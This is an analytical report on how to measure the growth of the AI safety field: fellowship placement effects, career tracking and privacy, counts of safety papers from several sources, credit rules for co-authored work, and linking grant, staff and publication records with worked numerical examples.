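A placement rate is the share of a programme's graduates who work in the field afterwards. The programme's effect is the difference between that rate and the share who would have worked in the field without it. After the 2022 alignment course, 123 participants were working on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. The organisers compared people's original plans with their later careers and concluded that 85 of the 105 had already wanted to enter the field. They believed that most of the other 20 would not be in it without the course.

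MATS may still have helped the 85 get there sooner. Kidd, who runs MATS, says his programme emphasises acceleration over conversion because training a researcher takes a long time and mentors are scarce. Many of the people it rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers. He thinks that without MATS, a typical fellow would apply for a grant, move to a research hub and email mentors in the hope of a reply.

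A single follow-up can miss that a fellowship brought people into the field sooner. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety in each of the next four years. Among 100 similar people who didn't attend, 40 do so in the first year, 60 in the second, 75 in the third and 80 in the fourth. A survey in the fourth year would find no difference, even though the fellows had contributed 65 more years of work (40 + 20 + 5 + 0). It is therefore worth collecting outcomes at several dates.

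Most programmes rely on asking alumni what difference the programme made. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That total includes people who said only "possibly", and few people can say with much confidence what they would have done otherwise. An audit of 17 programmes, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants.

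Rejected applicants would make a useful comparison because they also wanted to enter the field, and the best ones to follow are those who nearly got in. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety two years later, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 14 points either way with groups this small, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts for a precise estimate.

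This comparison would still overstate the programme's effect if MATS had picked the applicants most likely to succeed anyway. There is some evidence that its choices are noisy. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff may therefore be fairly similar. However, the ratings cover only people who got in, which makes the applications look less informative than they are.

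Some rejected applicants also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before. If the programme raised the chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, but a quarter of the waiting list got in later, comparing the original groups would show a difference of only 15 points. Others will join a different fellowship, so the comparison will measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option. That is useful to a donor choosing between programmes, but it would understate the benefit of having fellowships at all.

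Choosing at random among borderline applicants would remove the doubt about selection. Kidd has set out the case for this, and imagines waiting 6 to 18 months for the results. He also thinks that jobs and papers may be misleading measures of the real goal, which is to reduce the risk from AI. He is right, but every evaluation in the field has this problem, and a programme that doesn't change people's careers is unlikely to reduce the risk by training them. Following up past applicants would be cheaper than a trial and would not require turning anyone away by lottery.

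MATS, at least, appears to agree that its data should improve. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS acknowledges that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will build a record of fellows' careers and research, and will judge the programme by the difference it makes rather than by raw outcomes.

### Career profiles and reported departures

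People don't always update their profiles when they change jobs. If 12 people leave an organisation each year and take four months on average to update their profiles, about four former employees will appear to work there at any time. ERA's page has the same problem. It lists two different current employers for one former fellow, and places another at the US AI Safety Institute, which changed its name in June 2025.

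Waiting a few months before looking people up catches most late profile updates. Profiles usually give the month a job began, so a tracker can check in June where people worked in January. This misses people who never update their profiles, and they belong in the "unknown" column, not with their last known employer.

Job titles are harder to interpret. "Member of technical staff", a common title at AI companies, doesn't show whether someone works on safety. Asking people directly doesn't always resolve this. One MATS alumnus who selected "AI capabilities" in the 2024 survey described the job as "Alignment and pretraining" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model).

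With so few people involved, decisions about whom to count change the result. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities. It then removed two people who had not finished an eligible programme and two who had answered late, which lowered the figure to 1.4%, or one person. Keeping the two late answers would have made it 4.1%.

With 1.4% in capabilities, there were 35 alumni with safety jobs or internships for each one in capabilities. In MATS's longitudinal career data, the ratio was only about 8 to 1. The definitions and dates may differ, but the large gap is also consistent with alumni who went into capabilities being less inclined to answer. Clay separately estimated that about 30 of his fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety.

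Lists of destinations like these show where people ended up, but not who moved between employers. The figure of 200 or more MATS alumni at named organisations is a single total, so it doesn't show how many went from OpenAI to Anthropic, or from a nonprofit to the AI Security Institute. Measuring such moves requires listing each organisation's safety staff on a given date and following them over time, as with the 100 invented people.

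Comparing moves between employers also requires rates. Suppose 20 of the 200 safety staff at a large company leave for a smaller one, and 5 of the smaller company's 40 go the other way. Four times as many people moved to the smaller company as left it for the larger one, but the smaller company's staff were slightly more likely to switch (12.5%, compared with 10%).

News reports are a poor substitute for these lists because they favour famous people who leave in protest. A team of 50 might lose eight people in a year and hire 14. If five of the eight publish critical resignation letters, and newspapers cover the letters but not the hires, a tracker built from news reports would show the team shrinking to 45 when it had grown to 56. The letters can't be used to calculate how many people left, but they may still be the most important thing that happened there, since they can reveal why experienced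 people lost confidence in the company.

A table of employers misses moves within a company. An engineer who transfers from an AI company's product team to a safety job there adds to the safety workforce, but the table shows the same employer as before. It also misses moves from safety to product work, which a company has more reason to keep quiet about.

### Protecting the people in the data

In a field this small, a table can identify people without naming them. The invented table has 22 cells for people who changed category, and 19 of them contain fewer than five people. One cell shows a single move from government to a nonprofit, and anybody who knows the government institute could probably work out who that was.

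Percentages carry the same risk. The analysis of MATS's 2025 survey breaks results down by cohort, and one cohort has only four respondents. If a result for that cohort is 0% or 100%, anyone who knows that a friend in it replied also knows the friend's answer. Anonymous quotations can also identify people. In the 2024 survey, one unnamed person described a new job in enough detail for colleagues to recognise them, including the employer, the starting month and the manager's name.

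The usual protection is to hide any cell below a minimum, such as five people, but that isn't enough if a reader can recover the hidden number by subtracting the other cells from the row or column total. The tracker then has to hide another cell in the same row and another in the same column, or merge categories or years. Merging nonprofits, companies, government and universities into one category in the invented table would remove most of the small cells, but it would also hide the movement from nonprofits to companies that many readers wanted to see.

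Existing projects handle personal data differently. AI Watch publishes named people and their positions, so anyone can check and correct an entry, though most of its positions still have no category. Clay publishes only totals and considers requests for the raw data case by case, asking people outside the major AI safety organisations to explain why they want it. The MATS admissions analysis replaced personal details with a code for each applicant, which still showed when someone had applied twice to the same cohort.

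A tracker that follows careers over several years should at least use codes in place of names. The file that links codes to names should be stored separately, and as few people as possible should have access to it. Data on rejected applicants need the most care, because those people never joined the programme and may not want a future employer to learn that they applied. Programmes that hope to track them should ask for permission on the application form, before anyone knows the result.

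## Counting research papers and their authors

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers published about 56,000 articles on AI safety according to one count and 585 according to another. Neither total is a mistake, because a paper count depends on where the compiler looks and what qualifies, even more than a headcount does. Papers are still worth counting because they give dates, names, employers and often funders. Counting them also picks up university researchers whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

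### A broad definition and a very large index

The larger figure comes from the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). For 2019 to 2024, it lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. China has 6,772 articles (12%), and Germany and Britain have about 2,500 each. The national figures don't add up to the total because an article with authors in two countries counts once for each, and some articles list no country.

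ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal harmful side effects in real use. This definition covers bias, explainability and resistance to noisy data as well as alignment. It leaves out research agendas and most public policy work, so the almanac is a poor guide to AI governance. The ten companies with the most articles include the engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

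The almanac draws on an index of more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop a classifier. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. In testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8%. If those rates held across the whole index, false positives would outnumber missed articles, and the true total would be about 52,000.

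The published scores may not hold across AI research as a whole, because precision usually falls when the target is rarer. The scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, compared with 2–3% of all AI research.

ETO has published three editions of these figures, including *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023.

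| Period | Safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

In the third column, America's share of safety research almost halves. The share may well have fallen, but comparing editions can't show by how much, because the data must have changed too. The last two periods differ only in that 2024 replaces 2018. ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the swap should have raised the American total, but it fell by about 1,700. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields.

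Figures for China need extra care because the almanac covers only English-language articles and ETO has lost access to some sources of Chinese journals that it used to include. ETO also warns that the latest two years in the index may be materially incomplete at any time.

### Keyword searches on arXiv

Many AI researchers post papers on arXiv, a free public site, before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Searching arXiv for safety phrases is the easiest way to count safety papers. The genealogy of AI safety that supplied some of the funding figures above includes a search that joins these phrases with "or", so a paper that matches five of them counts once. The count rose from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025.

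The genealogy's author also ran a separate query for each research topic. In an earlier version, the interpretability query included the bare word "interpretability". Researchers across machine learning use that word, for example to describe a medical model whose reasoning a doctor can follow, so the query returned a large part of the general literature. The author replaced it with narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" (working out the computations inside a model) and "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable features), and the count fell severalfold, to 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. A query for truthfulness found mostly ordinary research on chatbots' factual errors, so the author dropped it from the field's total.

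Adding up the topic queries would also count many papers twice. The RLHF query returns papers on constitutional AI, a way of training a model using written principles, and a broad alignment query returns papers on both. The RLHF query returns 25 papers for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025, so including it greatly changes any total.

Keyword searches tend to exaggerate growth even when they count each paper once. Researchers often work on a subject for years before settling on a name for it, so a search for that name misses the early papers. "Agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents, dates from about 2013, yet the phrase barely appears on arXiv before 2024. Some of the elevenfold rise since 2021 must come from researchers adopting a shared vocabulary. The genealogy's author also widened the topic queries over time, adding synonyms and searching abstracts as well as titles, and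 acknowledges that this explains much of the apparent jump in those series. The genealogy publishes the exact query beside each number, so anyone can rerun it for every year.

Following citations avoids the problem of vocabulary. One compiler began with about 350 safety papers, collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and had Claude keep the 3,000 or so that were clearly about safety. The database later grew to almost 4,000 papers published since 2020. But it favours subjects close to the starting papers and tends to miss work never posted on arXiv. For example, it had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published early research on interpretability.

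### Reading every paper at three conferences

The 585 comes from the count used in the earlier example of correcting for classifier errors. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences, and marked 2,328 (4.2%) as safety. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

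| Year | arXiv keyword search | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 351 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 427 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 890 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | | 999 | 8.3% |

The main advantage of this method is that it can separate growth in safety research from growth in machine learning as a whole (last column), because conferences publish a complete list of the papers they accept. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose 24-fold while the total number of accepted papers rose 2.6-fold, so safety's share rose ninefold.

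Silva found almost the same shares at ten conferences: 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two projects could easily have made the same mistakes. Both used models from the DeepSeek family, sorted papers into nearly identical categories, and included the same three conferences.

The two datasets also differ on the most common topic in early papers. In the conference count, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. In Silva's data for 2020, it was interpretability and related work, probably in part because Silva counts attacks on narrow vision models as reliability. The datasets contain only 26 and 34 safety papers from that year, so a few borderline decisions could change which topic is largest.

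Small numbers also make shares hard to interpret. Agent foundations went from six of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

The measured share also depends on how strict the classifier is. In every year, Silva's final share, which follows a stricter check, is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share from the first, more generous screening. Safety's share therefore rose about thirteenfold in the final count but only about fourfold, from roughly 2% to 8%, in the first screening. Both series rose by about six percentage points, so reporting the change in points gives a steadier result than reporting a multiple of a very small starting share.

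### Why the totals differ so much

ETO's total for 2019 to 2024 is almost 100 times the conference total, more because ETO searched more papers than because its definition is broad. ETO reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine for those years and says they make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies an index of about 2 million AI articles. The three conferences accepted 31,566 papers in the same period. ETO therefore searched about 60 times as many papers and classified 2.8% of them as safety research, compared with 1.9% at the conferences.

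That comparison still understates the effect of the definition. Work on misalignment is probably much more common at the leading machine learning conferences than in, say, engineering journals, so applying ETO's broad definition to the conferences would give a figure far above 1.9%.

The arXiv count falls between the two totals because anyone with a suitable paper can post it there. The three conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions, and much safety work never reaches them. In 2025 the keyword search found about five times as many papers as the conference count. Silva's ten conferences had 1,282 safety papers that year, so other conferences account for some of the gap. The rest includes workshop papers, rejected papers, reports and false matches.

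Dates also differ, because the arXiv search uses the submission date and ETO uses the earliest year in any of its sources. A paper posted in October 2024 might be accepted by a conference held in 2025, so the arXiv series can run up to a year or so ahead.

Anyone who combines these sources has to remove duplicates, since the same paper can appear on arXiv, at a workshop and at a conference. ETO treats two records as the same article if, for example, their titles and authors' surnames both match. Titles alone are unreliable because they can change between the submitted and final versions. The conference project could not retrieve the full text of 45 papers from ICML 2026 for this reason.

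### Growth since 2023

All of these methods show safety research growing, and the two with yearly figures for a narrow definition show it speeding up at the same time. Between 2023 and 2024, the arXiv total rose by 146% and the number of conference papers by 266%. Silva's count rose from 160 to 580 over the same period. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and research begun in response would have reached conferences at about the time of this increase, but the timing alone can't show that ChatGPT caused it.

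Whether safety is growing as a share of AI research depends on the counting method. Under ETO's broad definition, the number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but safety made up about 2% of AI research in both of ETO's first two editions. That definition includes explaining a model's decisions and making it robust to noise, which were already established subjects and grew along with the rest of the field. Research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control started from almost nothing and has taken a rapidly rising share of papers at the leading conferences. A donor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether safety is still neglected, depending on which definition they use.

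The conference count, like Silva's data, has very little on some of the subjects that worry people most, though much of the research on them appears elsewhere. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 9 are on AI control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to) and 3 are on biological risk.

### From papers to people

Counting authors probably overstates the size of the AI safety field. Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 authors across 6,442 safety and ethics papers, nearly 19 times McAleese's estimate of 1,100 people in the field. Including ethics explains part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably people who helped with one or two papers over six years while working mainly on something else.

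Roytburg and Miller also report separately on authors with at least two papers. This is a sensible way to exclude passing contributors, but it also excludes new researchers who have had time to publish only once. A better measure would divide the number of safety papers each author published by their total number of papers in the same period, so someone with two safety papers out of ten would count as 0.2 of a researcher. This measure would still assume that every paper takes the same amount of work, and it would leave out time spent on research that failed.

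Counting authors by name can merge two people called Wei Zhang into one author, or split one person who sometimes uses a middle initial into two. ETO warns of the second problem, and its index lists no author for 21% of articles. The index records each author's employer separately for each article, so someone who moves from Georgetown to Oxford is listed under Georgetown on older papers and Oxford on newer ones. Papers could therefore provide data on career moves, though publication can follow a move by months.

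### Full and fractional credit

Counting papers by organisation requires a rule for crediting joint work. Suppose six of a paper's ten authors work at a university, three at Google DeepMind and one at a small safety nonprofit. *Full credit* gives each organisation one paper. *Fractional credit* divides the paper by each organisation's share of the authors, so the university gets 0.6 of a paper, Google DeepMind 0.3 and the nonprofit 0.1.

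| Organisation | Authors | Full credit | Fractional credit | Credit to the lead author's employer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Safety nonprofit | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 |

Full credit shows how many papers an organisation contributed to, but adding up the organisations' totals counts this paper three times. Fractional credit adds up correctly and suits comparisons of how much research organisations produce. It still treats all authors alike, although the nonprofit's researcher might have had the idea and done half the experiments. Giving all the credit to the lead author's employer requires knowing who led the work.

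Authors with two employers need a separate rule. If one of the six university authors also works at Google DeepMind, splitting that author's credit evenly gives the university 0.55 and DeepMind 0.35. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) instead counted one affiliation per author, preferring any of the eleven companies and universities they studied. If DeepMind were on their list and the university were not, DeepMind would receive 0.4 and the university 0.5.

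Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With full credit, the companies had 383 papers on safety and reliability, and the universities had 795. With fractional credit, the totals fell to 255 and 438. The universities' total fell more because a larger share of their co-authors came from elsewhere, so the companies' share of the combined output rose from 33% to 37%.

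Missing records can affect a count more than the method of assigning credit. OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of this study's papers, contained none from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites. Their data still lacked the full record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. That paper would have raised the study's total for OpenAI, 17,709 citations, by almost three-quarters.

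### Affiliations and acknowledgements

Most papers list the authors' employers on the first page, and many acknowledge funders near the end. The conference project searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match, since a paper can mention Anthropic only because it tests one of Anthropic's models.

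About 600 papers, or 26%, had a verified link. Only 150 of these were from 2026, or 16% of that year's 954 papers. The nine papers from 2019 are too few to be a reliable starting point, so it is more reliable to compare 2026 with 2019 to 2025 as a whole, when about a third of papers had links. Organisations in the safety field publish more each year, but researchers with no visible connection to them have increased their output much faster.

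The true figures are somewhat higher, because the search covered only first-page affiliations and the opening part of the acknowledgements. The project estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The error would be more serious if the list lacked newly founded organisations, because the search would then miss a larger share of recent papers than of older ones and exaggerate the fall.

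Rankings of organisations depend on how papers are credited. When the project assigned each paper to one main organisation, MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counted any affiliation, Google DeepMind came first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. The first ranking favours MATS because a fellowship could get credit for a paper through the acknowledgements alone, whereas a company got credit only if its own authors led the work. The project also admits it was more lenient with Mila than with the companies.

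Of the papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy appears far more often than other philanthropic funders, as its grants would suggest, but in only about 5% of the papers. This fits the earlier finding that the largest philanthropic funder may not pay for most safety work. Universities, governments and companies presumably paid for much of the rest.

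Acknowledgements certainly understate Open Philanthropy's role. A MATS fellow might thank MATS without mentioning that Open Philanthropy funds it. Open Philanthropy also changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so searches need to include both names. But even if the true number of papers it supported were three times the number that acknowledge it, that would be only about one in six of these papers.

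A paper's funding acknowledgment doesn't show the size of the grant. One award to a university lab could appear in 30 papers and pay for a small part of each, while a large grant for training or policy work might not appear in any.

### What AI companies choose to publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* judges companies' priorities by their published research. It draws on 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, dated up to 2025. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and the author then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of the research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

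A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website that the analysis did not cover. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over time, the omission could explain the whole decline. The author replied that a second version would have to include the site, and released the classifications so that others could check them.

Relying on titles alone causes further errors. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is an Anthropic paper on interpretability, but its title gives a classifier little evidence of that. The items are also hard to compare, because DeepMind's are entries in an index of papers while the others are posts on a company's website. The author acknowledged this and suggested using preprints, weighted by number of authors. Another project, which mapped companies' technical safety research, let each company decide what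 counted as a paper. It included Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic called them papers on its website.

A second critic thought no such improvement could fix the method, because companies rarely publish research that makes their leading models more capable. DeepMind does publish a lot of work on scientific applications, which makes its safety share look small beside companies that do less science. The author, who had expected successful results to become public after about six months, asked whether leaving out research unrelated to language models would help, or whether only private data could answer the question. The critic replied that private data would, unfortunately, be necessary.

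A made-up company shows how strong this effect could be. It runs 100 projects a year, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities, and publishes most of the safety work.

| | Projects each year | Published in the first year | Published in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Capabilities | 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Safety's share | 20% | 65% | 43% |

The published share is more than three times the real share in the first year, and it then drops by 22 percentage points although the company's research hasn't changed. Anthropic's decline could have a similar explanation. The analysis's author also raised this possibility, noting that the people who build Anthropic's products might have become more vocal.

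Companies can also become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held papers back for competitive reasons. If a company withholds capabilities research first, it will appear more committed to safety because safety papers will make up a larger share of what it publishes. The number of safety papers at least measures what other researchers can read and build on, but dividing it by the company's total publications adds an error that outsiders can't correct.

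## Linking money, people and papers in one dataset

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, leads a group that studies what happens inside language models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it as the David Bau Interpretability Group, with 12 FTEs, but grant records name the university as the recipient. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* lists $1,095,017 for the group's work, and its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) lists $116,072 for one postdoctoral researcher. The university is also the recipient of an earlier grant of $562,128. A program that joined these records by name would fail to link the group's 12 FTEs to the university's grants, which total almost $1.8 million.

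### Identifiers, names and hosts

Grants, jobs and papers are best attached to a permanent identifier for each organisation and person instead of to a name. Names go in a separate table with the dates when each was in use. Another table holds dated relationships, such as those between a lab and its host university or a project and its parent organisation.

US charities already have tax numbers, and many researchers have an ORCID, a free code that journals use to tell authors apart. But Bau's lab has no tax number of its own, so a tracker would have to create a code for it. Individuals who receive grants need codes too. Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for Neel Nanda's independent research on interpretability, and a dataset that allowed only organisations as recipients could not record that grant.

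Someone compiling this dataset could build on AI Watch, whose code was still changing in January 2026 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The genealogy would be harder to extend. It has columns for the funder and topic but mentions the recipient only in a free-text description, so connecting its grants to staff or papers would require reading every entry.

Links between rows need a source and a confidence rating, as the rows do, because a match can be wrong even when both records are right. The link between Northeastern's grants and Bau's lab deserves high confidence because the grant descriptions mention him, while a link based only on similar names deserves much less.

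Real name changes show why the dates and relationships matter.

| Organisation | Other name in the records | What the dataset should store |
|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic | Center for Emerging Risk Research, then Polaris Ventures | One organisation with three dated names |
| FAR.AI | FAR AI, Fund for Alignment Research | One organisation with several spellings |
| METR | ARC Evals, until December 2023 | A team inside another nonprofit that became independent |
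| Transformative AI Fund | "Formerly LTFF" | Two funds, the second replacing the first |
| David Bau's lab | Northeastern University | A lab and its host |

METR changed its name when it left the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC still exists, so merging the two would be wrong, but a grant to ARC in 2022 may have paid for METR's early work. The genealogy dates METR to 2022, when the team formed, while McAleese's list dates it to 2023. The dataset can include both dates if it stores the team and the later nonprofit as stages of one history.

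The Transformative AI Fund needs its own entry in the dataset, although Manifund describes it as the former Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund is giving it about $0.9 million, and merging the two would record this as a grant from a fund to itself.

### Testing for false and missed merges

A *false merge* treats two organisations as one, and a *missed merge* treats one organisation as two. False merges are easy to make in AI safety because its organisations have such similar names. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety is a university centre. The Frontier Model Forum, the GTR foundation in Berlin and the data company Mercor each have an "AI Safety Fund". "CAISI" can mean an American government centre or a Canadian institute, and merging those two in the genealogy would create a single body with $46.5 million.

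Matching on the university's name can also fail. Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million for research at Harvard led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. The only Harvard entry in the 2025 headcount is a student group, so a program that picks the closest match would assign the professors' grant to that group.

Missed merges are harder to notice because nothing in the data looks wrong. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for FAR AI, but the headcount lists FAR AI under its older name. Even within the headcount, the technical table lists "Google DeepMind" and the non-technical table lists "DeepMind".

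Each kind of error needs its own test. To find false merges, someone checks a random sample of the program's merges by hand. If 6 out of 200 are wrong, the false-merge rate is 3%.

A good way to find missed merges is to choose 100 recipients at random and have someone who hasn't seen the program's results search every source for their other names. If that person finds 40 true matches and the program made only 34 of them, the program missed 15%. Sampling random pairs of records would turn up very few missed merges. Trace opened with more than 1,800 recipients, which makes about 1.6 million possible pairs, and nearly all of them are obviously different. The checker should also review all the largest grants, because one wrong match there can matter more than fifty among small ones.

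Simple automatic checks can also help find matching errors. A grant from an organisation to itself, or one dated before the recipient existed, suggests a false merge. An organisation with only staff or only funding recorded may have a second record that should have been merged with the first. Doubtful pairs of records can stay separate with a "possible match" link, so users can see whether merging them changes the result.

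### One list of topics

Records of money, people and papers also need a shared topic list, but existing trackers use very different ones. The genealogy has 18 topics, and the count of papers at three machine learning conferences has 17. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals listed 21 research areas in five categories. Its adversarial machine learning category included tests of AI control and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, which the genealogy treats as separate topics. That distinction can't be recovered from the five categories alone, so a tracker should keep the most specific label available and use a published table to translate it into broader ones.

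Some trackers assign topics to whole organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gave each recipient one or two causes. The 2025 headcount gave each technical organisation one category, which puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety FTEs in interpretability and none of Google DeepMind's 30. Anthropic makes up about a third of the 122 FTEs listed under interpretability. Splitting an organisation between topics would be more accurate, as long as its shares add up to 100%.

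The genealogy and the headcount classify government institutes under different topics. The genealogy puts the British taskforce's £100 million under field-building, while the headcount puts 50 of the institute's staff under evaluations and another 25 under governance. For the European AI Office, the genealogy puts the money under evaluations and the headcount puts the people under governance. A chart of money per person by topic would therefore divide one institute's budget by another's staff. Moving the British money to evaluations would raise that topic's total from $97 million to about $222 million.

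### Why the series need a delay

A university might receive a grant in June, hire a researcher the following January and publish the first paper a year after that. Comparing 2025 grants with 2025 papers therefore matches new funding with research that earlier funding paid for.

No single delay fits every grant. Manifund reports a $190,000 grant in January 2024 that paid consultants to write questions about dangerous weapons and cyberattacks. The resulting test of hazardous knowledge in language models, WMDP, came out that March. A public award, by contrast, can take years to pay out. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, announced $9 million for Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets researchers study the internal computations of large models. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, shows $6.2 million legally committed so far, up from $1.6 million at the start.

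When two yearly series are both growing steadily, shifting one against the other until they line up does not reveal the delay between them, as the example of a hypothetical field shows.

| Year | Grants | Papers | Papers per $1 million, same year | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 100 | 10 | | |
| 2 | $20 million | 200 | 10 | 20 | |
| 3 | $40 million | 400 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
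| 4 | $80 million | 800 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Every assumed delay between funding and papers fits the data perfectly, but each gives a different number of papers per dollar. More years of the same growth would not help. Only a sudden change, such as a funder's collapse, can show which delay is right, and only if nothing else changed at the same time.

Real series are less smooth, but a handful of points is too few to establish the delay. With the genealogy's figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals for 2020 to 2024 have a correlation of 0.55 with the number of safety papers on arXiv one year later (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved exactly in step). Replacing the fund's 2023 and 2024 totals with those on its own chart, which dates and counts the same grants differently, raises the correlation to 0.93. Even 0.93 would be weak evidence about the delay, since both series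 rose over the period and many other funders paid for the papers.

A better method is to link individual papers to grants through their acknowledgements and measure the months between the award and the paper's first appearance. The 120 conference papers that credit Open Philanthropy would be a good place to start. The tracker has to follow each year's grants for several years, because a recent grant will have produced only its quickest papers. If half of a grant's papers take one year and half take three, the average delay is two years, but anyone who measures it after 18 months will get one year.

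### The 37-fold gap in interpretability

The genealogy reports that attention to interpretability, measured by arXiv papers, is about 37 times what the topic's $1.04 million in grants would predict. The calculation is:

gap = topic's papers / (papers per dollar across all topics × topic's money)

The gap equals the topic's share of papers divided by its share of money. For example, if the field averaged 30 papers per $1 million, a topic with $1.04 million would be expected to have about 31 papers. If it had 1,150, its gap would be 37.

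The $1.04 million figure is much too low. A single grant from Open Philanthropy, $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose's research at EleutherAI, is more than twice as large. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* records another $737,000. Adding the Harvard grant and the three to Northeastern brings the total to $6.15 million from six grants.

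Smaller grants include the $230,000 in Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* and $50,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for FAR.AI. The total comes to $8.16 million with these, FAR.AI's $100,000, Nanda's grant and $1.56 million for Timaeus, which is also classed as interpretability in the headcount.

| Money counted for interpretability | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The genealogy's grants | $1.04 million | 36.9 |
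| The six grants above instead | $6.15 million | 6.2 |
| Plus the smaller grants and Timaeus | $8.16 million | 4.7 |
| Plus NSF's award | $17.16 million | 2.2 |
| Plus one year of Anthropic's 40 staff at $300,000 each | $29.16 million | 1.3 |

The last two rows are debatable. NSF's award pays for shared infrastructure, which some people would not count as interpretability research, and the $300,000 is only an illustrative cost. But company spending is clearly too large to ignore, since Anthropic and Goodfire together account for 69 of the 122 interpretability FTEs in the headcount. The genealogy's grant total excludes Anthropic's own research budget and Goodfire's $50 million from investors, which it lists separately.

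The genealogy also includes $83.6 million that could not be assigned to a topic, mostly broad grants for technical safety. If a tenth of that went to interpretability, the original gap would fall from 37 to about 4. Another $326 million, nearly half of the money with an assigned topic, is classified as field-building. Fellowships in that category train people who go on to write interpretability papers, but the fellowship money is not counted as interpretability funding.

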